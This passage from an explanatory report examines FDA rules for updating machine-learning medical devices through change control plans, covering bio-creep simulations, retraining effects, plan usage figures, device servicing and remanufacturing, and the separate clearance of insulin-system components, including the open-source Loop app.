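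The following year, the company retrains the model on a larger set of scans, mostly from the new scanner. The model now finds 940 of the 1,000 clots on those scans, but only 880 of the 1,000 on scans from the original scanners. The interval for the original scanners runs from about 86 to 90 percent, so the update fails. The company would have missed this if it had looked only at the overall result, because the model found 91 percent of clots across all 2,000 scans, which is better than the original 90.

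The FDA wants every protocol to state what happens when an update fails its test. The company records the failure and does not release the update, so hospitals keep the previous year's version. The company may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted files among the test scans. Here the model has apparently lost some of what it had learned, so a repeat would not be justified.

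The company can train another model on more of the older scans, if its re-training method permits this, and test that model. It should be careful about reusing the same test scans, because if it trains enough models, one may pass by luck.

### Changing the plan or departing from it

If the company decided that 87 percent was too strict and wanted to lower the threshold to 85, it would need a new submission, because the FDA expects nearly any change to an authorized plan to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the device has changed little, reviewers will concentrate on the revised plan. A Special 510(k) may be enough when established methods exist for evaluating the revision, but a company can't use one to get its first plan authorized. For a first plan, the FDA accepts a full 510(k), a De Novo request, an original PMA, or one of the higher kinds of PMA supplement. The FDA has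 to make an affirmative decision on the submission, which appears to rule out the 30-day notice and the annual report.

If the company wants to make a change that was not in the plan, such as detecting a second disease, it uses the ordinary rule to decide whether the change needs a submission. If the change was in the plan but the company did not follow the protocol, it will probably need a new submission, because a plan contains only changes that would otherwise have needed one. The ventilator company therefore has to submit its retrained model after changing the reference standard, even if the model is better.

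The FDA also authorizes a plan for a specific version of the device. In the FDA webinar, staff explained that a manufacturer must resubmit the plan with the modified device if it makes a significant change outside the plan.

The FDA calls it a deviation when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan. Releasing the failed update would be a deviation. A deviation generally makes the device adulterated and misbranded, which are legal terms for a product that a company may not sell. The FDA can then ask a court for an injunction or have the products seized. A manufacturer can leave out a planned change, or file a 510(k) for it, without deviating from the plan.

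The company judges for itself whether an update has met the criteria, so its quality system matters here too. For a PMA device, the FDA must refuse the plan if the company's manufacturing methods or facilities don't conform to the quality rules. But for a 510(k) device, the FDA can withhold clearance for failing to conform only when the failures are substantially likely to create a potential for serious risk to health.

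### Predicates and labeling

After the successful update, hospitals use a version that finds 92 percent of clots on scans from the original scanners. A competitor that cites the program as its predicate must still compare its product with the earlier version, which found 90 percent. Under section 515C, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan can serve as a predicate.

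This prevents products from becoming the standard for later ones when the FDA has not seen their test results. But it also means a competitor may be able to get clearance for a program less accurate than the one hospitals already have. The updated version can become a predicate once the FDA clears a later 510(k) from the manufacturer that includes it. In that review, the FDA wants a summary of the changes made under the plan so that it understands how the device now performs, but it does not intend to re-examine whether each change was adequate.

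The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labeling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan for changing it, and that updates may alter its performance, its inputs or how people should use it. After an update, the manufacturer should describe what changed, which data it used and how well the device now works. It should not describe changes it hasn't yet made, since labeling a device as having a feature it lacks could be illegal. The public summary of the FDA's decision should also cover the planned changes and the performance they must achieve, but the manufacturer may leave out trade secrets. A hospital may therefore know that an update is coming but not exactly how the manufacturer will test it.

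### Canada, the UK and Japan

In October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published five guiding principles for these plans in MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. According to Med-Tech News' *MHRA, FDA and Health Canada publish five guiding principles*, a plan should be focused and bounded, meaning that it describes specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and it should follow the principles of risk management. It should also be evidence-based and transparent, and take account of the device's whole life cycle. These principles are consistent with the FDA's guidance but much less detailed, so two regulators could agree on them and still disagree about whether a particular plan is acceptable.

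Japan had a similar scheme in law before the United States, called Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice (IDATEN). RAPS (2021), a professional society for regulatory specialists, dates it to September 2020. Like section 515C, it covers medical devices in general. In Japan, the manufacturer files a separate application to have its change plan confirmed, while in the United States it includes the plan in its submission for the device. Japan's regulator decided to publish a list of products with confirmed plans, according to PMDA's *Disclosure of Information Related to the Application for Confirmation* (2025). Manufacturers may not be getting the full benefit of the scheme. JFMDA's *Final Study Report for Review of SaMD utilizing AI* (2026), from a federation of Japanese device associations, lists the effective use of IDATEN among the points that need further discussion.

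### Changes nobody foresaw

One objection to these plans is that they cover only changes the manufacturer thought of in advance. The intensive-care company could not have planned for an ability it discovered by accident. The more a product improves by gaining new functions, the smaller the share of its future changes a plan can cover. The FDA's advice to list only a few specific changes makes plans narrower still.

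But a manufacturer doesn't need to foresee every detail of a change. The plan specifies the test that a retrained model must pass, so nobody has to predict the model's weights, which would be impossible. The skin-lesion plan covers any smartphone or tablet with a good enough camera, including ones that don't exist yet. A manufacturer that wants to make an unforeseen change can still use the ordinary process, and has lost only the effort it put into the plan.

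I think the objection is stronger when it concerns unforeseen effects of a planned change.

Suppose a retrained embolism program meets its targets for sensitivity and specificity but now misses clots in patients with scarred lungs. If the protocol has no separate test for those patients, the company can release the update and still be following its plan. Under the ordinary rule, FDA reviewers would have seen the results before the release and might have asked about those patients.

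The FDA tries to reduce this risk by asking manufacturers which high-risk groups they will test, and how they will notice if performance in one group declines after an update. These questions are only recommendations, and the company answering them may itself have overlooked the affected group. The risk seems tolerable for a program that answers one question about one kind of image, because specialists already know most of the ways it can fail and can choose test scans that check for them. Choosing such tests is much harder for a device that generates open-ended text.

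## How small approved changes add up, and the record so far

A device can get steadily worse even if every update passes its test. Suppose the maker of the embolism program may release any update whose sensitivity is at most two percentage points below the previous version's. If the original finds 90 percent of clots, the first update 88 percent, and the second 86 percent, both updates pass. After ten updates the program could be down to 70 percent, so it would miss 300 of every 1,000 clots instead of 100. In general, if the rule permits a loss of d per update, k updates can lose up to k × d.

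A series of approved changes can gradually make a product worse, which statisticians call bio-creep. The term comes from drug research, where a company may only have to show that its new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each company compares its drug with the latest one to pass, the drugs can gradually get worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) apply the term to software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They think the risk is higher for software because companies can change it so quickly and easily.

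The figure of k × d is a worst case. A company normally has to show with statistical confidence that the loss is smaller than the margin, so an update that loses the full two points will usually fail. An update that loses one point is more likely to pass, and ten of those would still bring the program down to 80 percent.

A company might unintentionally propose a worse version by simplifying the model, switching to cheaper inputs, or training the model so closely on old data that it does badly on new patients. It can also have commercial reasons for making changes. According to Feng and colleagues, manufacturers have made changes of no benefit to patients to extend a patent or advertise a product as new and improved. Frequent changes to a product also make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with it.

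Requiring every update to improve something does not prevent bio-creep. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update improves one measure and loses only a little on the other, but together they leave the program 1.25 points worse on both.

### Repeated testing

An unacceptable update can also pass by luck, because a company can test it on only a sample of scans. Suppose such an update has a 5 percent chance of passing. If a company tries ten of them and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With twenty, it is about 64 percent.

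This can happen even if the company compares every update with the original version, and bio-creep can happen even if every test measures performance perfectly, so a regulator has to deal with both.

The simplest remedy for repeated testing is a stricter test. If each of the ten bad updates had a 0.5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be just under 5 percent. But a stricter test rejects more good updates unless it uses more data. For a typical comparison, a company would need nearly twice as many test scans to keep a good update's chance of passing at 80 percent.

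The calculation also assumes that the company uses fresh scans each time. If it reuses the same scans, the real error rate may be higher than the calculated rate.

### Six approval policies in simulation

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies that a regulator might adopt for updates. Four are simple. Under Fixed, the company never updates the device, and under Blind, it releases every update. Under Reset, it compares each update with the most recently approved version, and under Baseline, it compares each update with the original. Reset and Baseline use tests with a 5 percent error rate.

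The researchers designed the other two policies to limit errors over a series of updates. They define a bad approval as approving a version that is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version. Under the first policy, BAC (for "bad approval count"), the company compares each candidate with every earlier approved version, from oldest to newest, and drops it at the first failure. Each candidate also uses up part of an error allowance, which the company gets back only after a set time. In the simulations, this kept the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 periods to 0.2 or less.

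Under the second policy, BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"), which uses similar comparisons, the company gets a larger allowance each time it shows that a version is clearly better than the last one that passed this test. The policy limits the number of bad approvals relative to the number of these improvements, so a company that keeps improving its product can make an occasional mistake. Feng and colleagues proved that both policies stay within their limits as long as the patients and the data source do not change.

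Each simulation ran 50 times on an imaginary diagnostic program and allowed a loss of up to five points in sensitivity or specificity. The table gives sensitivity in percent for three of the simulations.

| Policy | Proposed updates slowly get worse: final version | Proposed updates improve, then fluctuate: final version | Company retrains on more and more data: average over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
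| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1 | 92.2 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 |

In the first simulation, the company alternated between losing 2.5 points on one measure and gaining 1.25 on the other, as in the example above. Under Reset, it released about nine updates on average, and the program lost about seven points of both sensitivity and specificity. Under the other policies that required a test, it released about one update, and the program lost about a point.

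Baseline did much worse in the second simulation. The original version was weak, so nearly any later version could pass when compared with it. The company released about 42 updates, many of them worse than versions its users already had. Reset did slightly better than the policies with error limits. Reset's danger therefore depends on which updates the company proposes, and a regulator cannot know that in advance.

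In the third simulation, patients waited longer for improvements under the more cautious policies. Every policy except Fixed ended at about 95 percent sensitivity, but average sensitivity over the run was 92.2 percent under Blind, 84.0 under Reset and 82.5 under BAC and BABR. Most of the delay therefore came from requiring a test at all, and the error limits lowered average sensitivity by only another 1.5 points. The limits had a similar effect in another simulation, where each proposed update was four points better than the version in use. Average sensitivity there was 77.1 percent under Reset, 75.7 under BABR and 75.3 under BAC.

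The guarantees for BAC and BABR depend on stable conditions. Feng and colleagues also simulated a changing population in which a version could be better than its rival in one period and worse in the next. The proposed updates were worse on average but looked better at certain times, and BAC approved some of them. The final program had a sensitivity of 63 percent, compared with 77 percent if the company had kept the original version. This is a serious limitation because a changing population is often the reason for retraining.

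The researchers also concluded that no automatic policy could limit errors forever without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggested that experts could reassess a device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. The FDA requires nothing like this for 510(k) devices.

### Comparison with the authorized baseline

A fixed authorized baseline limits how much performance can be lost over many updates. Under the embolism company's plan, for example, sensitivity can't fall below 87 percent, barring errors in testing, however many updates the company makes.

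The FDA also recommends comparing each update with the most recent version. This would catch some of the bad updates that got through under Baseline, but it could still let small losses add up. Suppose a new version may be up to three points worse than the original and up to two points worse than the latest version. The company first improves the program from 90 to 96 percent. Its next four updates could then take it to 94, 92, 90 and 88 percent without breaking either rule. Comparing each update with every earlier version, as BAC does, would stop the decline at 94 percent. The company would have to keep its old versions working and run them on the new test scans, which seems a modest burden for software.

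The baseline can also move. An updated version can become a predicate through a later 510(k) that includes the updates, though not through the plan alone. If the program's performance had fallen to 87 percent by then and the FDA cleared it, a new plan with another three-point margin would permit 84 percent. FDA reviewers would at least see the current performance first, and could refuse clearance.

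Comparing updates with the original version can also fail when the scans change. The original may have found 90 percent of clots on the scans of its day but only 80 percent on scans from newer machines. An update that finds 79 percent on the newer scans is nearly as good as the original on those scans, but much worse than what the FDA authorized. A minimum score, such as 87 percent for every group of scanners, would block that update.

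An update can help some patients and harm others, and no choice of baseline settles how to weigh the benefit against the harm. González and colleagues point out that neither the FDA's recommendations nor the EU's AI Act makes clear what counts as a deterioration. They want manufacturers to decide before authorization how to handle such cases and which statistical tests to use.

### How often companies retrain their devices

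Bio-creep requires a long series of updates, and few AI devices have had such a series, at least in public records. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) grouped 567 FDA authorizations up to July 2023 into 416 distinct AI devices. It counted a new authorization as an update if the manufacturer cited its own earlier AI device of the same type as the predicate. Of the 416 devices, 101 had at least one update, but manufacturers reported retraining on new data for only six. González and colleagues cite this paper for their 2 percent figure.

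Even those six manufacturers disclosed little. Three gave some idea of how much data they used. One cited "400 scans" for a prostate program, and another said it had used twice as much as before for a breast cancer detector. The other three said only that they had used more data.

The true number of retrained devices is probably higher. Another 22 devices had model changes that the manufacturers did not specify, which could include retraining. The method would also miss retraining that a company did under a plan or decided needed no submission. But the study is good evidence that companies rarely took a retrained model back to the FDA.

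The most common update was a new prediction task, which 55 devices added. For example, one program that had detected only wrist fractures expanded to the ankle, elbow and other parts of the body. Wu and colleagues suggest that companies have a stronger financial incentive to sell new features than to improve the old model. Retraining also costs money, since the company has to buy data and pay experts to label it.

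### Retraining for a new hospital

Wu and colleagues also tested how retraining affects a model. They trained models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, each using chest X-rays from one of three sites: Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. They tested each model at the other two sites, retrained it on 5,000 X-rays from one of them, and tested it again at that site and the original one.

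They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The NIH model scored only 0.645 on X-rays from Boston. Retraining raised this to 0.883 but lowered the model's score on NIH X-rays from 0.835 to 0.691.

The same thing happened in all six pairings of an original site with a new one. On average, retraining raised the AUC at the new site by 0.075 and lowered it at the original site by 0.176. The largest loss was in the Boston model retrained for NIH, whose AUC on Boston's own X-rays fell from 0.878 to 0.610, which is not much better than guessing.

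A single update can therefore do more damage than a long series of small losses. A company that tested only at the new hospital would see an improvement each time and might send the new version to every customer. It would find the damage only if it also tested on X-rays like those in the original review, so a fixed baseline needs suitable test data as well as a target score. An argument for local updates is that if the company gave the new version only to the new hospital, the loss elsewhere wouldn't matter.

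The experiment probably exaggerates the risk for a careful manufacturer. Wu and colleagues used a standard method to retrain on X-rays from the new site alone, rather than mixing in old ones to prevent catastrophic forgetting. They also studied only one condition and one type of network.

### How many devices have plans

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent count for AI devices. The study identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, and 43 of them (5.4 percent) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

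Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7 percent. But *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) lists only 15 AI devices among the 53 devices of all kinds that had plans by the end of 2024. That is fewer than the first paper found for 2024 alone, so the two counts can't both be right.

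Inconsistencies in the FDA's records may explain part of the disagreement. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint that uses data through April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, but for nine of them the FDA's database did not match the device's public summary. Researchers who search the database will therefore get a different total from those who read the summaries. The 34 fits reasonably well with Dabek's 43 for all specialties, so the best estimate seems to be that about 5 percent of new AI devices have plans.

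Use of these plans is growing. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 radiology devices in 2025, and the preprint counts 170 devices of all kinds with plans, over three times Carvalho's total for the end of 2024. In radiology, most of the planned changes involve retraining on new data, extending compatibility to more equipment, or optimizing the algorithm.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers are still unidentified. They found that companies with differing levels of experience could generally get a plan authorized. Use may be low partly because plans don't cover the changes companies most want to make. A new prediction task, the most common update in the study by Wu and colleagues, would often fall outside the device's intended use and need a new submission even with a plan.

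All of these figures count authorized plans. They do not show how many companies have released an update under one.

At least one company has updated its AI software under a plan that the FDA authorized with the original device. The software, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and the company tested it on patients who were not in the training data. For subgroups of patients, the company compared the new version with the previous one. That comparison is reasonable for a single update, but if the company relied on it alone for many updates, performance in a subgroup could gradually decline while the overall figures stayed on target.

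### How much of a plan the public can read

A hospital or researcher checking for bio-creep would need to know how well the device performed at authorization and how much of that performance the plan allows it to lose. The public summaries often leave this out. In the 2024 study, only 49 of the 168 AI devices had both sensitivity and specificity reported.

In Dabek's study, 90 percent of the summaries of devices with plans listed the planned changes, 83 percent mentioned the protocol for making them, 74 percent explained how the manufacturer would notify users, and 72 percent mentioned an impact assessment. Of the manufacturers with a notification plan, 70 percent would use the labeling or instructions, and 33 percent would put a notice in the software.

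But a summary can mention a protocol without giving enough detail to judge it. The radiology preprint scored the summaries out of eight for completeness, and the scores ranged from zero to eight with an average of five. It found little or no mention of continuous monitoring, or of how much performance must drift before the company retrains the model. The scores cover only the public summaries. FDA reviewers see the whole plan, which may be much better.

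### Recalls and patient outcomes

IntuitionLabs, summarizing published studies, reports that about 5 percent of authorized AI devices had at least one adverse event report and that manufacturers recalled 5 to 6 percent, mainly because of software bugs. This is somewhat reassuring, but a low rate of reports can also mean that nobody noticed the harm. If a program misses a clot and the radiologist misses it too, the patient's doctors may never suspect the software.

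We also can't learn much about plans from these figures, because they don't separate devices with plans from those without. One study of recalls and adverse events covered 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023, according to Radiology Business' *Fewer than 30% of FDA-cleared AI devices share key safety, adverse event*. Nearly all AI devices with plans came after that date.

Evidence from trials is even thinner. The search described earlier found only three AI devices tested on patient outcomes. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that, in the same search, only 12 of the 1,357 devices had any posted trial results, and three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. Radiology also accounts for most of the AI devices with plans.

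There is decent evidence that companies can get plans authorized and that some use them, but hardly any on whether this makes patients more or less safe. To find out, researchers could compare missed diagnoses before and after each update, or recall rates for similar devices with and without plans. They would need to know which version each hospital was using and when, but an update under a plan does not produce a new public summary.

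## Changes and combinations made by someone other than the manufacturer

A predetermined change control plan binds only the company that holds it. If a hospital's engineers alter the embolism program themselves, the manufacturer's plan doesn't cover their work, and they have made no commitments to the FDA. Outsiders also build most scaffolds. Device law treats outsiders differently depending on whether they repair a product, alter it, sell something that works with it, or use it on their own patients.

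### Servicing and remanufacturing

The main guidance on altered devices is the FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024). Servicing means repairing or maintaining a device so that it meets the original manufacturer's safety and performance specifications and serves its original intended use. Remanufacturing means doing anything to a finished device that significantly changes those specifications or the intended use. The FDA decides which category applies based on the work done, regardless of what the firm calls itself, so the same repair shop can service one scanner and remanufacture another.

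A remanufacturer is legally a manufacturer, so it must generally register with the FDA, list the device, follow the quality rules, and report deaths and serious injuries. If the altered device needs marketing authorization, the remanufacturer must get it before doing the work. A firm that only services devices has a much lighter burden. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024), the FDA kept its limited oversight of independent servicers despite objections.

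Improvements count as changes too. In one FDA example, a repairer replaces the cracked lens of an endoscope with a lens from another model by the same manufacturer. The other model has FDA clearance and gives a better image. The repairer has still remanufactured the endoscope, because its image no longer matches the original specification. So a part authorized in one device isn't automatically authorized in another.

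The FDA is stricter about software. It has a flowchart for outsiders who change physical parts, but it tells them not to use the flowchart or its risk assessment for software, because the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate. Instead, it lists software activities that are probably not remanufacturing, such as installing the manufacturer's updates, reinstalling its software, going back to an earlier configuration, scanning for viruses and managing user accounts. Most other software changes probably are remanufacturing, although an outsider who disagrees can document the reasons.

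The FDA's examples of remanufacturing include adapting a networked device from Windows to Linux, and changing a remote service link that only showed a device's status so that technicians can control the device through it. The second change is quite like giving a language model a new tool, because a connection that only carried information now lets someone act.

Under these rules, a hospital that reinstalls the embolism program after a crash is servicing it, but retraining the weights on the hospital's own scans is probably remanufacturing, even if the new version finds more clots.

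Someone other than the manufacturer may not know whether a change counts as servicing or remanufacturing. In a 2018 report, the FDA concluded that most of the complaints and adverse event reports it had received about bad servicing were actually about remanufacturing. FDA staff later explained in a webinar that repairers can remanufacture a device unintentionally if they lack the instructions for restoring it to its original specifications. Without the specifications, a repairer also can't tell whether the repaired device still meets them. The agency encourages manufacturers to provide the instructions.

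### Accessories and clinicians' own use

An accessory is a device that supports or adds to the performance of another device, called the parent. The statute directs the FDA to classify an accessory by its own intended use, regardless of the parent's class. A company that sells a program to sort the embolism program's alerts by urgency may need its own authorization for the sorting program. Unlike a remanufacturer, though, it doesn't become the manufacturer of the embolism program.

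Clinicians have more freedom to use and alter devices. Device law generally allows a radiologist to run the adult embolism program on a 15-year-old's scan, even though this is outside the program's indications. The statute bars the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient for any condition. FDA regulations also exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they alter devices solely for use in their own practice.

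This exemption exists because the FDA regulates products, while the states license doctors and can discipline them. Patients can also sue, so others already supervise the radiologist's decision. The manufacturer doesn't have this freedom and can't promote the program for children. A doctor who sold an altered version to other clinics would lose the exemption.

### Separate categories for the parts of an insulin system

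Neither the rules on remanufacturing nor those on accessories give patients an easy way to combine devices from different companies. The FDA found one for automated insulin delivery, which people with type 1 diabetes use to control their blood sugar. Too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition, and too much can lower blood sugar enough to kill.

An automated insulin dosing system has three parts. A glucose monitor takes readings from a sensor under the skin, software called a dosing controller calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump delivers it. In 2018 and 2019, the FDA used De Novo requests from two companies to create a category for each part. If it had authorized only complete systems, every new combination of monitor, controller and pump would have needed its own review.

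| Part | FDA category | Regulation | Date of classification | First device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Integrated continuous glucose monitoring system | 21 CFR 862.1355 | March 27, 2018 | Dexcom G6 |
| Pump | Alternate controller enabled infusion pump | 21 CFR 880.5730 | February 14, 2019 | Tandem t:slim X2 |
| Dosing controller | Interoperable automated glycemic controller | 21 CFR 862.1356 | December 13, 2019 | Tandem Control-IQ |

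All three categories are in Class II, so later products can use the 510(k) pathway if they meet the special controls for their type. This loosened the rules for monitors. Older ones were in Class III and needed premarket approval, according to T1D Exchange, a diabetes research organization.

**The monitor** must meet numerical accuracy limits. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires a clinical study comparing its readings with laboratory blood tests. For adults' readings between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter, the usual target range, the company calculates the share within 15 percent of the laboratory value. The lower 95 percent confidence bound for that share must exceed 70 percent. With 1,000 independent readings, 720 accurate ones would narrowly fail and 730 would pass.

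Other limits cover rarer and more dangerous errors. At least 99 percent of readings in the same range must be within 40 percent of the laboratory value, again with statistical confidence. No reading may be above 180 when the true value is below 70, because a controller could then trigger a dose of insulin for someone whose blood sugar is already too low. The monitor must also send its data securely and without gaps long enough to stop a connected device from working as intended. Its manufacturer therefore has to consider products that other companies make.

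**The pump** must deliver the amount of insulin that the controller orders. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) has the manufacturer set the accuracy specification, rather than fixing one for all pumps. The manufacturer must test enough pumps to show that they meet it across the full range of doses, and publish the results in the labeling. The pump must also detect hazards such as a blocked tube. If it loses contact with the controller, it must keep the patient safe, for instance by returning to a preset delivery rate.

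**The dosing controller** has the broadest requirements because it makes the decisions. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data on how well it works in the people who will use it. The manufacturer must also show that the patient will stay safe if a connection fails and that the software will keep working safely when it receives data outside expected limits. When the FDA authorized the first controller, it warned that lost connections or security flaws could still lead to incorrect doses despite these controls, MobiHealthNews reported.

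### How a controller gains a new partner

Suppose a company wants its cleared controller to work with another company's pump. In its original submission, the controller company had to specify how well a pump must perform and explain how it would make sure connected pumps met that specification. The pump needs clearance in the pump category, unless the FDA decides that another type of pump is suitable.

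The two companies then have to make their products communicate. Each must have a process for sharing its interface specification, which sets out how its device exchanges data and commands, and for checking that the partner has implemented it correctly. The devices must authenticate each other, so that a pump doesn't act on commands from a stranger's phone. The devices also share information such as how much insulin is left.

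The controller company needs a plan for dividing responsibilities with the pump company after the products go on sale, including handling complaints, investigating problems and reporting injuries. Finally, it has to name the pump in the controller's labeling and describe the configuration patients can use.

If a patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low overnight, the cause could be a false reading, a bad calculation or a faulty pump. Both the controller and the pump must therefore keep records of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. Investigators may be able to tell which part failed by comparing the two records.

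This resembles a change control plan, because the FDA reviews the criteria for a partner before the company has chosen one. The three classification orders don't state whether adding a partner requires a new 510(k), so the ordinary test for changes presumably applies. But a company that has authorized criteria and a method for checking whether a pump meets them should find it easier to show that a new pump doesn't significantly affect safety.

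### What patients built without authorization

Before these categories existed, some patients wrote software that read a glucose monitor, calculated a dose and sent commands to a pump, and they put the code online for free. One of these open-source systems was Loop, an iPhone app originally developed by Nate Racklyeft and Pete Schwamb. Users built the app from the code themselves and often needed a small radio device called a RileyLink to connect the phone to the pump. Neither the software nor the combination was authorized, even if the pump and monitor were.

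On May 17, 2019, the FDA (2019) warned patients and clinicians against using unauthorized devices to manage diabetes. It had received a report of a serious adverse event involving a patient who used an unauthorized device to convert an authorized sensor's signal into a glucose value (Healthcare Purchasing News, *FDA Safety Communication*, 2019). If such a value is too high, a dosing program that relies on it will give too much insulin. The FDA recognized that people used unauthorized devices for reasons such as personal preference and cost (American College of Physicians, *Do not use unauthorized devices for diabetes management, FDA warns*, 2019).

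One report can't show how often these systems caused harm. No manufacturer was responsible for them, so no company had to report injuries, and the true number could have been much higher. But later studies were fairly encouraging.

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 adults and children for six months after they started using Loop. The share of time their glucose stayed in the target range rose from 67 to 73 percent. The study had no control group, and its participants were already managing their diabetes well. Some authors were from Tidepool, a nonprofit that was seeking authorization for a version of Loop.

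*A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* describes a smaller British study with a similar weakness. It compared 30 people who used open-source systems with 38 who used a commercial one, the Medtronic 670G. The open-source users spent 78.5 percent of the time in range, compared with 68.2 percent for the others. But people who can build their own system may also be unusually good at managing their diabetes.

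The CREATE trial dealt with this problem by assigning people at random to two groups. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that the trial ran for 24 weeks at four sites in New Zealand. One group used AnyDANA-loop, which runs an open-source algorithm on a phone. The other had a pump and a glucose monitor but no automated dosing. The trial was open-label, meaning everyone knew who had which treatment.

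Burnside and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. Of the 97 participants, 44 used the open-source system. Their time in range rose from 61 to 71 percent, while the control group's fell from 58 to 55 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 19), or over three hours a day. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

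This is good evidence that the algorithm worked, but weaker evidence on safety, because a trial this small can easily miss rare harms. With no severe events among 44 people, the true risk over 24 weeks could still have been as high as about 7 percent. The trial also compared the system with a pump without automated dosing, so it doesn't show that patients would do better with it than with a commercial system. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, discuss a separate randomized trial of another open-source system, AndroidAPS. They found its results similar to those of commercial systems, but the trial had only 20 participants and four-week treatment periods.

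### The clearance of Tidepool Loop

Tidepool announced in 2018 that it would seek authorization for a version of Loop. It submitted a 510(k) in December 2020, a year after the FDA created the controller category. The evidence included the Loop Observational Study, which collected data from people using the system in daily life, according to Innolitics' *Software as a Medical Device, Therapeutic, Real-World Evidence, Pediatric*. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop on January 23, 2023 (FDA, 2023).

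Patients aged six and over can use the cleared app by prescription. It adjusts the steady supply of insulin automatically and, if the patient confirms, gives extra doses to correct high blood sugar. The American College of Physicians' *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023) reports that the algorithm can work with other companies' devices if they meet acceptance criteria set in advance. That flexibility didn't require a change control plan, as the 510k Database's *K203689 Tidepool Loop* lists no authorized plan for the device.

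One reading of this history is that unauthorized builders acted before the rules covered their systems. Patients were already combining parts from different companies when the FDA issued its warning in May 2019, seven months before it had a category for the software at the center of those systems. They took risks, and some benefited. Waiting for an authorized version of Loop would have taken until 2023.

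Another reading is that the rules eventually accommodated their work. Tidepool could seek authorization for the dosing software alone, without making a pump or a monitor, and could use data from people who had started using Loop before it was authorized. If the regulator had simply tried to shut these systems down, it would have lost both the product and the data.

Both readings seem right, but the second needs qualification. The FDA's review took 767 days, including time spent waiting for Tidepool's answers. The clearance covers only Tidepool's product, so a patient who downloads Loop's code and changes how it predicts glucose still has an unauthorized system. The FDA created the categories in response to requests from Dexcom and Tandem, two established companies. The open-source builders may have influenced the agency's thinking, but the orders don't mention them.

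Clearance also didn't require other companies to cooperate. *FDA Authorizes Tidepool Loop, an Automated Insulin Dosing App*, from the diabetes charity JDRF, reported that Tidepool had not announced which devices would work with the app at launch. Later that year, DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop* reported that Medtronic and Tidepool had stopped developing a compatible pump system and that Insulet was devoting its resources to its own Omnipod products. Tidepool's technology eventually reached patients through a new pump called twiist.

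Large companies also use the controller category for their own systems. In December 2025, FDA cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm, which Insulet installs on its own pump (FDA, 2025). Separate categories therefore let companies mix parts without ensuring that they will.

### Why the parts could be reviewed separately

The FDA could review the glucose monitor, controller and insulin pump separately because they exchange so little information. The monitor sends a glucose value, and the controller sends a command for an amount of insulin. Engineers can list the commands that a pump will accept and test how it responds to an impossible one. A language model sends its tools free text or code, so the range of possible commands can be far wider.

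The FDA was also able to define good performance. A laboratory test can check whether a glucose reading is right, and a technician can measure how much insulin a pump delivers. The controller is harder to judge because the right dose depends on what the patient eats and does next. That may be why the FDA requires clinical data for it instead of a fixed accuracy limit. But doctors generally agree on which outcomes to measure, such as how long a patient's glucose stays in range and how often it drops dangerously low.

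Finally, each part of an authorized system has a manufacturer that is responsible for it, and the controller's manufacturer needs a plan for investigating problems that involve more than one part. The patients who built Loop themselves had no such manufacturer to call if the app gave the wrong dose. Tidepool took on that responsibility for its own version.

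## Medical devices built on another company's language model

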